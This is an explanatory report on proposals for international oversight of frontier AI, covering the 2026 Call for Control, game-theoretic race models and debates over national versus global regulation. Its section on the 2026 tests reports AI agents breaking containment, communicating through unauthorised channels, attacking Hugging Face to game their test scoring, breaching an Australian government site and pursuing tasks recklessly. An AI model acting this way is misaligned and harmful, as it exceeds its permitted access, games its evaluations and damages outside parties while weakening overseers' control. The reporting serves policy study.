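# Institutional Design for International Oversight of Frontier AI Development

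## What international oversight of frontier AI would involve

Under international oversight of frontier AI, several states would jointly set rules for the companies that build the most capable AI models, check compliance, and respond to violations. In early December 2026, no international body had this job. The governments of more than 30 countries had signed a public appeal to explore creating one or had joined talks on the appeal. The United States opposed any global regulator.

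Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building them, so the models it covers change as the technology advances. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so many more companies can soon afford a model that only a handful can afford today. An institution's mandate, the tasks and powers its founders give it, therefore cannot rest on a list of models. Many proposals instead use a threshold, a preset level of capability, harm or compute that triggers a duty or a decision, and someone has to keep that threshold up to date. Compute is the processing power used in training, counted in single arithmetic operations (FLOP).

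Oversight of development differs from rules on everyday uses of AI, although one law can contain both. The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates uses. As the Norwegian government explains in *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway*, the Act has since February 2025 banned systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. It sets strict requirements for a small class of high-risk systems and requires only that users of limited-risk systems know they are dealing with AI. Oversight of development starts earlier, with the training run, the weeks or months in which a company uses a new model internally, and the tests before release. A model can do damage at those stages, before it has any customers. Rules on hiring software or chatbots would not have covered the incident in July 2026 when, as the Straits Times recounted in *Singapore joins EU and other nations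 in call for control*, OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software.

The boundary is not sharp, because the AI Act also puts duties on the makers of general-purpose models. *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026), from the Hungarian outlet Infostart, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technological sovereignty, argued in October 2026 that the Act is adequate to the risks of runaway systems. But the Act is one jurisdiction's law, and it reaches foreign developers mainly through what they sell in Europe.

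### From the first proposals to the turn of 2026

Proposals for an international body predate the current models. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law and AI, includes Wilson's 2013 proposal for an Emerging Technologies Treaty. If a body of experts found reasonable grounds for concern about a line of research, the treaty would require states to regulate or suspend that research. In 2018 France and Canada planned an intergovernmental panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel. The plan became the Global Partnership on AI, a forum for like-minded governments and their experts.

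The idea reached a wide audience in May 2023, when three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need something like an "IAEA for superintelligence". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites. The founders described an authority that could inspect AI systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how widely they deployed a model. Altman headed OpenAI, a leading developer, so he was asking for inspectors with power over his own company. Much of the later literature starts from the nuclear comparison, either building on it or attacking it.

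Governments chose a softer approach, starting with a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at the first AI summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including China, signed it. The next day, ten countries and the EU agreed with leading developers that government agencies would test new models before and after release. A report from the law firm Pinsent Masons shows that China was not part of this agreement. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 governments and the EU agreed to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*.

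Later summits covered a wider range of topics. At the Paris summit in February 2025, France gathered a coalition on AI's energy use, which Norway joined (Norway's digitalisation ministry, *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI*, 2025). A year later, ministers from Canada and Norway met on the margins of the summit in India to discuss cooperation on sovereign technology and AI (*Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation*, 2026). None of the four summits set up a body with authority over developers.

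In its 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue among governments. The General Assembly has since created both, with 40 experts on the panel. The advisory body did not recommend an agency with powers of verification and enforcement, but it thought one might become necessary if the risks grew more serious.

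The incidents in testing made the question more pressing during 2026. China moved first, launching the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in July with headquarters in Shanghai and 29 founding members. Its functions include setting standards and matching AI supply with demand, according to an Indian Express column, *Don't wait for consensus on AI governance*. In September Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI called for slower development, and the Finnish and Norwegian initiative followed within two weeks.

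### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. The text is short, and its signatories address a different group in each of their three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks.
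2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

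Here, a standard is an agreed, written requirement for how developers build, test, secure or report on their models. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. Verification means checks that give one party evidence that another is keeping an agreement.

The wording commits nobody to much. Making testing mandatory, rather than a voluntary promise by companies, would require a law, and the signatories do not say whose. An institution that "enables" verification might send its own inspectors, or it might only publish a method for national regulators to follow. It would convene states at a threshold, but the signatories do not say whether those states could then order a developer to do anything. As the Straits Times noted, the signatories also do not openly ask for a slowdown.

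*World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) lists other gaps. The Call is not binding, specifies no thresholds and creates no agency or global testing regime. It also does not mention a budget or legal form, so the institution could rest on a treaty, a General Assembly resolution or an agreement among willing governments. Either a small secretariat that organises an emergency meeting every few years or an inspectorate with a right to enter data centres would satisfy the third request. This vagueness probably helped to bring in governments as different as Denmark's and Kazakhstan's.

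In its announcement *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the Finnish presidency counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at launch. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Eleven of the countries were European: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain. The other nine were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

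The text stayed open for endorsement, and 28 countries had endorsed it by about the start of October, according to the Indian Express. Leaders from 31 countries later took part in an online meeting on the Call, which Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026) dates to 28 October. Romania, which had not signed at launch, sent its foreign minister. Attending a meeting is a weaker commitment than signing, so 31 is best read as the number of countries willing to talk. *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*, in the Romanian newspaper Cotidianul, reports that experts from interested states are due to discuss possible international mechanisms next.

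Which countries had not signed at launch matters more than the exact count. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were all missing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States rejects the premise. It has dismissed any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", at the UN or elsewhere, and two days before the launch President Donald Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry (Jakarta Post, 2026, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*). China accepts the UN as the main channel for governing AI but distrusts agendas it regards as Western, and it has its own organisation, WAICO. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20. Although neither the United States nor China had signed,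 their officials were discussing a bilateral channel for concerns about AI.

Soon after the Call, in late September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House, which contained voluntary commitments with no stated means of enforcement. In October, 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wrote in an open letter that voluntary commitments were not enough. According to Infostart, they proposed a body that would set industry-wide containment standards and keep a public register of serious incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign because he thinks the incidents mainly reveal engineering errors and provide little evidence about existential risk.

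France's contribution was the Paris Call, which the Canadian prime minister's office published on 9 November as the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). It is separate from the Nordic call, though the two share signatories. The first to sign were France, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. BetaKit reported in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, to give early warnings and to shut systems down when things go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

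Later that month the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked member states to start discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, Emmanuel Macron, the French president, told the meeting by video that 18 heads of state and government had signed the Paris Call and argued that companies should have to accept its principles as a condition of market access. None of these texts creates an institution.

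### The functions an institution could have

Ho and colleagues, who included researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, listed eight functions that international institutions could perform, then sorted them into institutions. Four of the functions concern science and technology: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and widening access to it. The other four concern rules: setting norms and standards, helping to put them into practice, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips, data and the models themselves.

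"International Institutions for Advanced AI" sketches four idealised institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish a scientific position on opportunities and risks. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international standards, help states and developers apply them, and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies, would develop or acquire models and spread access to them. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the compute and model access they need for safety work.

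Ho and colleagues also judged how far each function would serve different aims, and their answers were more cautious than the nuclear comparison would suggest. For making development and use safe, they gave a "yes" to scientific consensus, standards and help with implementation, but only a "maybe" to monitoring and to control of inputs. They gave those two a "yes" for managing geopolitical risk, because states that see AI as a source of power may hesitate to regulate it unless they can check on one another. Their 2023 survey of existing efforts found several forums for consensus and some early work on standards, but little support for implementation and little oversight or certification.

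The Institute for Law and AI's review divides the field into seven models and lists 49 proposals for new AI institutions. The table matches each model with the closest design from Ho and colleagues and with an existing body that authors commonly cite as a precedent.

| Function | Closest design in Ho and colleagues | Usual precedent | What the precedent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Commission on Frontier AI | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Assesses climate research for governments without prescribing policy |
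| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | None | Conferences of the parties to the UN climate convention | Bring states together regularly to negotiate a common response |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Advanced AI Governance Organization | International Civil Aviation Organization | Sets aviation standards that states apply through national rules |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Advanced AI Governance Organization, if it monitors compliance | International Atomic Energy Agency | Checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons |
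| Stabilisation and emergency response | None | Financial Stability Board | Brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators to watch for threats to the financial system |
| International joint research | AI Safety Project | CERN | Runs a shared physics laboratory for its member states |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance | Helps poorer countries to obtain vaccines |

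The two schemes match only loosely. The Frontier AI Collaborative, for example, might build models as well as share them, which would also put it under joint research.

The third request of the September Call covers several of the functions in the table. Setting standards belongs to the coordination of regulation, and enabling verification belongs to enforcement. Convening states when a model crosses a threshold is closest to emergency response, for which Ho and colleagues propose no institution and *International AI Institutions* records relatively few proposals. The review suggests two precedents for emergency response that the AI literature had barely used: the World Health Organization's procedure for declaring an international health emergency, and the 1986 convention that obliges states to give early notice of a nuclear accident. Both deal with who decides when a response is needed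 and what other states must then be told, which the Call's signatories left open.

A new organisation is also only one way to provide these functions. States can regulate at home and rely on the effects abroad, apply existing international law to AI, or adapt existing bodies. In the review, "institution" covers formal organisations such as the World Trade Organization, small treaty secretariats and informal groups such as the G7. The Call refers to building on existing mechanisms, which leaves most of these options open. Recent practice favours the less demanding options. According to the review, states have tended to extend old norms and adapt old bodies rather than found new ones, and the United States has been moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements.

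## The case for international oversight and the case against it

On 23 September 2026, two days after Norway and Finland launched their Call, the UN Security Council met in New York to discuss the dangers of increasingly capable AI. It was the Council's first meeting on that specific subject, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Most of the arguments for and against an international body came up at the meeting.

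All four people who briefed the ambassadors wanted states to cooperate more closely. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists their requests. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents. He went further than the others by also asking governments to license frontier AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed ways for states to verify one another's commitments, and narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested requiring companies to share complete records of what their agents do.

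Governments were more divided. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that France called for an international framework and China for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation, while the United States repeated its opposition to a global regulator.

### Four arguments for acting together

Frontier AI can harm people in countries whose governments have no authority over the developer. A government writing safety rules mainly considers the effects on its own citizens and companies, so it will tend to demand less caution than it would if it also counted harm to foreigners. States face the same problem with river pollution and nuclear accidents, and a common remedy is an agreement that obliges each of them to take precautions and warn its neighbours. This is reason enough for a similar agreement on AI, but it does not show that one body must regulate every developer.

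Competition is a reason to bind rivals to a shared agreement. Safety work takes time, and a developer or state that skips some of it may reach a valuable capability first. Each has a reason to cut corners if it expects its rivals to, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. A promise by one company does little to change this. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* estimates that removing any single company would cause less than a 10% slowdown, since its staff and computing power would probably go to competitors. "The race is not a law of nature," Bengio told the Council, adding that companies which claim they would slow down if they could are able to. He is right that they choose to race, but an agreement could still make it much easier for them not to.

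Developers can also avoid national rules by working in another country or by keeping a model out of the market that the rules cover. The best evidence comes from America's controls on exports of AI chips. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, that remote access to foreign data centres supplied nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. If frontier work can move, rules have to apply wherever it can move to. For now that may be only a few countries, because a frontier developer would find it harder to relocate its staff and data centres than to rent chips abroad. An agreement among those countries could prevent most of this avoidance without every country having to join.

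The fourth argument is about fairness. People outside the countries that develop frontier AI bear part of the risk but have no say in how much risk developers take. If those who bear a serious risk should have some say in it, present arrangements are unjust even if nothing goes wrong. António Guterres said in February 2026 that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of countries" or by a few billionaires (quoted in The Telegraph India, *We reject global AI governance*). An international body would only partly meet this demand. It would give a voice to governments, some of which do not answer to their own people, and if a few rich states founded and ran it, most of the world might still have no say.

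### What happened in the 2026 tests

During 2026, models under test at four American developers entered outsiders' computer systems. The best documented case is the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI called a "warning shot". OpenAI was testing several models on very hard cybersecurity problems, with weaker safeguards than it puts on its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and communicated with one another through unauthorised channels.

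Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' messages and found that about 700 agents took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the automatic scoring of their test worked so that they could fool it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also describes how slowly OpenAI noticed its agents' involvement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

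A less dramatic case in Australia matters more for international oversight. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened public and non-public files. The Straits Times' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June* calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Investigators did not believe the agent had reached personal information. OpenAI said it noticed the activity in August, and that its models had been looking for answers to their tasks. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, according to Newsit's *Σάλος στην Αυστραλία* (2026). The Australian public learned of the breach on the day of the Security Council meeting.

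In May, a Google Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a test by an outside firm, Irregular. Irregular had mistakenly left an internet connection open, and the model's fictional target had the same name as a real business. Google learned of this in late July and said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked. Google argued that disclosure was unnecessary because the model had caused no damage and had stopped once it recognised a real company's systems. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that outside observers disagreed and saw a serious failure of containment. In August, Meta disclosed an incident also linked to Irregular. Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test* reports that Meta denied its incident involved an escape from a test environment or a sophisticated attack.

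Anthropic has reported four cases in which it told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, when the connection was live. All four occurred in tests built by a single outside partner. The earliest case dates from January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The company first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, but after a closer study it concluded that the models had also behaved badly by explaining away evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned task.

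Some security researchers blamed the Hugging Face break-in on poor engineering, specifically a badly isolated test. If they are right, the case for an industry-wide response is weaker, as Jacobs (2026) points out in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. That explanation fits Google's case and part of Anthropic's, but it fits OpenAI's less well, because OpenAI's agents broke through controls the company had deliberately put in place. It also leaves out one of Anthropic's findings. When researchers replayed the worst incident and gave the model clearer signs that its targets were real, it still took offensive actions, and it stopped only when they gave it unambiguous evidence that they were.

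The incidents show that a model can harm outsiders, including a foreign government, before any customer has used it, and that victims depended on the developer to notice the intrusion and tell them. The known damage was small. The incidents do not show that models seek power for its own sake, or that an international body would have prevented what happened. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have been enough in its own cases, and any national legislature could require that. Government testers can fail too. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

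AEI, an American think tank, noted that the Hugging Face incident would not have triggered a duty to report under the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois or New York. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model that OpenAI held mainly responsible. American and European legislators could amend those laws, but Australia would have no vote on the changes. The incidents therefore make a better case for an international duty to warn affected states than for a worldwide regulator.

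### Why two states may race when both want safety

A small example makes the argument from competition more exact. Two states are developing frontier AI, and each can either be careful or race, which means cutting safety work to get ahead. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. A sole lead is worth 10 to the state that holds it, a shared lead is worth 5 to each, and falling behind is worth 0. A disaster lowers each state's total by 40, whoever caused it. The probability of a disaster is 1% if both are careful, 6% if one races and 11% if both race.

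Each state's payoff is the value of its position minus the expected loss from a disaster. If both are careful, each gets 5 − 0.01 × 40 = 4.6. A state that races alone gets 10 − 0.06 × 40 = 7.6, and its careful rival gets 0 − 0.06 × 40 = −2.4. If both race, each gets 5 − 0.11 × 40 = 0.6.

| | State B is careful | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A is careful** | A gets 4.6, B gets 4.6 | A gets −2.4, B gets 7.6 |
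| **State A races** | A gets 7.6, B gets −2.4 | A gets 0.6, B gets 0.6 |

Whatever its rival does, a state does better by 3 if it races than if it is careful. Racing improves its position by 5 and adds five percentage points to the risk of disaster, which is an expected loss of 2. So both states race, and each ends up with 0.6 instead of the 4.6 it would have had if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each state that races also leaves its rival worse off by 7, of which 5 is lost position and 2 is added risk. A third state that develops no frontier AI, but would also lose 40 in a disaster, faces an expected loss of 0.4 if both rivals are careful and 4.4 if both race.

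An agreement can change the choice by penalizing racing. Because a lone racer gains 3, the probability of detection times the penalty has to exceed 3. Inspectors would need to catch a racer more than 30% of the time with a penalty of 10, and more than 75% of the time with a penalty of 4. A penalty of 3 or less fails even if they catch every racer. Verification without consequences would therefore not stop either state, and the September Call mentions verification but no penalties. The states could also agree to share the prize. If a sole leader had to give the other state benefits worth more than 3, neither state would gain by racing, though someone would have to enforce the transfer.

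The states' choices also depend on how much each would lose in a disaster. If that loss is above 100, the added risk outweighs the 5 a state gains in position, so each state does better to hold back even if the other races, and they need no agreement. Below 100, each state races, although both would do better if neither did.

Much therefore depends on what governments believe about the prize and the risk, since a large prize and a small risk both favour racing. If a government thinks that racing adds one percentage point of risk rather than five, only a disaster with losses above 500 would make it hold back alone. In his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September, President Trump described AI as a race with China that America must win, and he criticised warnings of catastrophe (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*). Shared evidence about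 the risk could change the choice even without penalties, if governments accepted it.

An older and more general model gives a similar result. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) consider *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

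When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), or full safety if that figure is 1 or more. With μ = 1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the formula gives a 50% chance of disaster for two teams and an 80% chance for five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk to zero. Low enmity has the same effect as a very severe disaster in the two-state example, because in both cases a team has little to gain by winning compared with what it could lose.

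In the 2013 model, only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster, whereas in the two-state example every racer adds to the risk. At full enmity, a team in the 2013 model regards a rival's success as no better than a catastrophe. The two states are less hostile than that, and they still race even though each would much rather fall behind than suffer a disaster.

"Racing to the Precipice," a 2013 paper by Armstrong and colleagues, models an AI race in which knowledge about capability increases the danger. When two fully hostile teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%. A leader that can see a close rival behind it has more reason to take risks, so an inspectorate that revealed how advanced each state's models were might make things worse. But the model doesn't include inspectors who check safety itself, and Armstrong and colleagues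 suggest that agreements could move teams away from the dangerous outcome, although secrecy makes such agreements harder to reach.

In both models the rivals choose only once, but real governments choose repeatedly, and each can respond to a rival's racing by racing too. This threat can support restraint without a treaty, as long as each side can see what the other is doing.

### The objection that governments understand too little

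Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, presented the American case at the Security Council. According to The Indian Express, he said, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," and wanted the UN to only share best practices that help countries build their own expertise. Anews' *US totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence* (2026) reports that he saw no reason to pause development or to constrain it with new global structures. He said that Americans' elected representatives would regulate for Americans, and that other governments should do the same for their own people.

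The objection is serious because treaties change much more slowly than AI does. An international body would have to write its rules around tests that often miss what matters. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of the misconduct in its incidents, and the company considers designing tests that predict real behaviour an open research problem. When countries set their own rules, they can see a neighbour's test fail and try something else. A treaty that commits every country to the same useless test removes that comparison, and correcting the mistake may take years.

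However, national regulators and developers lack the same knowledge. Anthropic could not find a single cause for its model's biased reasoning, although it had the model, the training data and the transcripts. If this lack of knowledge is a reason to reject global rules, it should also count against the national regulation that Kratsios recommends and his confidence that the United States is keeping frontier AI safe.

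Waiting will not teach governments much either, since companies hold most of the evidence. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only one week of the agents' activity, although the first signs of trouble dated from May. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the investigators had six days to review more than 70,000 messages and files. Speaking about the investigation, Ajeya Cotra said that the industry would not get out of its trap without rules that apply to everyone. Requiring companies to report incidents and admit investigators would provide some of the understanding that Kratsios finds missing.

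So his objection is strongest against detailed international technical rules and weak against a common definition of an incident or a duty to warn, which require far less knowledge than a rule on how to train a model safely. His appeal to accountability is also incomplete, because electing their own government does not let Australian voters choose how an American company tests its agents.

Better science would probably not end American opposition. Kratsios had already said in February, months before the companies disclosed the incidents, that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. He argued that bureaucracy and centralised control would hold back AI's adoption.

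### The danger of concentrated power

A body that could stop dangerous AI development anywhere would hold extraordinary power. Courts and voters can check a national regulator that abuses its position, and companies can leave for another country. A global regulator would answer to weaker courts and no voters, and nobody could move out of its reach. Whoever controlled it could decide who may build the most valuable technology in the world, and might keep that control for a very long time. Bengio wants much more oversight than exists today, but he listed the concentration of power as one of his three main threats, along with misuse and the loss of control over AI.

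The body might also protect the companies that lead today. A large developer can afford tests, auditors and lawyers that would ruin a small one. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared privately with American legislators. The bill would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it. If a leading company can shape national rules, it can try to do the same with international ones, which fewer journalists and voters follow.

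Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have particular reason to worry. After the Hugging Face break-in, Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and others urged the US government not to ban such models, as Perrigo reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026). Delangue told the Security Council that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else. His company, Hugging Face, had just used a Chinese open model, which it could run on its own machines, to analyse the attack after commercial AI tools refused to process the code.

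Supporters of oversight can answer that a few companies and two governments already hold most of the power over frontier AI. Altman told the Council that the most important decisions should not belong to "labs in San Francisco alone". The founders can also make the oversight body less attractive for an ambitious state to capture by having it check developers but own no models or chips. A high threshold would spare small developers, at least at first.

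That reply is weaker for open models. Experts think open models trail the best closed ones by three to six months, and they are almost impossible to withdraw once released. A fixed threshold that covers only closed models today would soon cover open ones too. Regulators would then have to choose between raising the threshold and restricting models that many people rely on.

An oversight body too weak to abuse its power may also be too weak to deter racing. In the two-state example, an institution deters racing only if the expected penalty is greater than the gain. The founders could have the body establish the facts and leave penalties to member states. The body would then have no coercive power, but a state that raced might escape punishment if it had powerful allies.

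### Whether national or industry rules would be enough

Most frontier developers are American companies, so American law could reach most frontier work without a treaty. Congress can set penalties that courts will enforce, and it can change a rule without the consent of dozens of other governments. California and New York already require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois will soon make them hire independent auditors, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal talks. The federal government therefore has power over American developers, though in this case it used that power without a stable legal procedure.

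Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry regulator in the summer of 2026, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers police themselves. Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the idea, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake. An industry body could hire people who understand the models and revise its rules as fast as the models change, which would meet part of Kratsios's objection.

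Ramzanali and Lenhart explain that FINRA is a weaker precedent than it looks, because it enforces laws that Congress passed and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises its work. The advocacy group Better Markets finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers well even with that support. AI has no comparable body of law or supervising agency. An American industry regulator might be a useful addition to a statute, but it would have no authority over a developer in China.

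People who doubt that one country can regulate AI alone usually point to China. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Qian, quotes Amodei as writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. If he is right, how much America can regulate AI at home without falling behind depends on the size of its lead.

An analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that Chinese models are about six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers could not build on American progress. These developers train on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation, and also benefit from published research, smuggled chips and datasets that get cheaper with time. The estimate starts from computing power, of which America's top developers have about 16 times as much as China's.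 Past trends suggest this should give them a lead of about 13 months, which distillation cuts roughly in half.

ChinaTalk then considers two kinds of slowdown. In one, the government limits inputs to development, such as compute or the use of AI to automate AI research. America would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability takes several times more compute. As a rough estimate, if 16 times the compute is worth 13 months and every doubling counts equally, American developers that gave up half their compute would lose a little over three months, about half of the present lead.

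In the other kind of slowdown, developers keep building but hold finished models back for longer to test them. Chinese developers would then wait longer for new models to learn from, so a six-month delay might leave the gap about the same or even widen it. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States does not necessarily need an agreement with China in order to regulate.

Other estimates of China's lag fall in a similar range. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives three to six months, a lag that could almost double without distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that tighter controls on chips and distillation might widen the gap to nine months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* had argued a year earlier that safety rules cost too little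 to matter compared with America's advantage in compute.

These figures are less certain than they look, because evidence on distillation is scarce and public release dates do not show how long American developers keep their best models to themselves. America also cannot fully obtain both of the benefits described in the argument at once. An American slowdown also slows Chinese developers as long as they keep learning from American models. Cutting them off widens America's lead, but their progress then depends much less on America's, so America would lose more of that lead in a later slowdown.

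Even so, the estimates seriously weaken the claim that any American safety law would hand the lead to China, though they do not show that American law would be enough. If the lead is six or seven months, a Chinese developer reaches each dangerous capability that much later, under whatever rules China then has. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* likewise argues that people should expect a Chinese model to raise the same concerns in about six months that the best American model raises today.

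American politics may not allow a unilateral slowdown. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, has said that every month counts. But in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin dismisses the belief that China would race on if America slowed down. An agreement that let America and China check on each other would let both camps rely less on guesses about China's intentions.

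The two-state example can be adjusted so that one state is a secure leader, which gets 10 whether or not it races. Racing then adds nothing to its position and lowers its payoff by 2 through extra risk, so it will be careful without an agreement, much as ChinaTalk suggests. But if its rival races, the leader's payoff drops from 9.6 to 7.6, because its own laws do not reduce the risk that the rival creates. Countries with no frontier developers are in a weaker position, since their laws can restrict what they buy but cannot make either state careful.

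## Shared evidence, model testing and incident reporting

A country with no frontier developers can try to learn what foreign companies are building and what has gone wrong, even though it cannot make them more careful. An international body can help by assessing research, organising joint tests of models and passing on reports of incidents. These tasks require little of the states that do have developers, because each government keeps control over its own companies. They also respond to Michael Kratsios's complaint that governments do not understand the technology. The UN already has a panel that assesses research, and a network of government institutes already runs joint tests. Neither can oblige a government to act on the results, and governments still have no agreed way to pass incident reports to one another.

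### The Scientific Panel

The UN General Assembly created the Scientific Panel by consensus on 26 August 2025 through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel's 40 experts review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. They publish one summary report a year, plus thematic briefs when they see a need. They run no experiments of their own, and the resolution gives them no power to make a company open a model or hand over data.

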